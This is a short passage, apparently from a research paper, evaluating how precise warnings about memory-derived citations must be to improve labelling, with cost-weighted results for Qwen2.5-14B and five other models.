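Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. If the two mistakes are equally bad (c = 1), more than half of the warnings must be correct to improve the labelling. The best precision was 45%, so adding warnings made the labelling less accurate overall.

A false warning may be the smaller mistake, since someone only has to check a sound citation. If missing a claim that came from memory is three times as bad, warnings do more good than harm when their precision is above 25%. With mistakes weighted this way, warnings reduced the weighted total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but by no more than about 7% for the other five models. When a decision matters enough, the auditor can edit the passages behind it and ask the model again.
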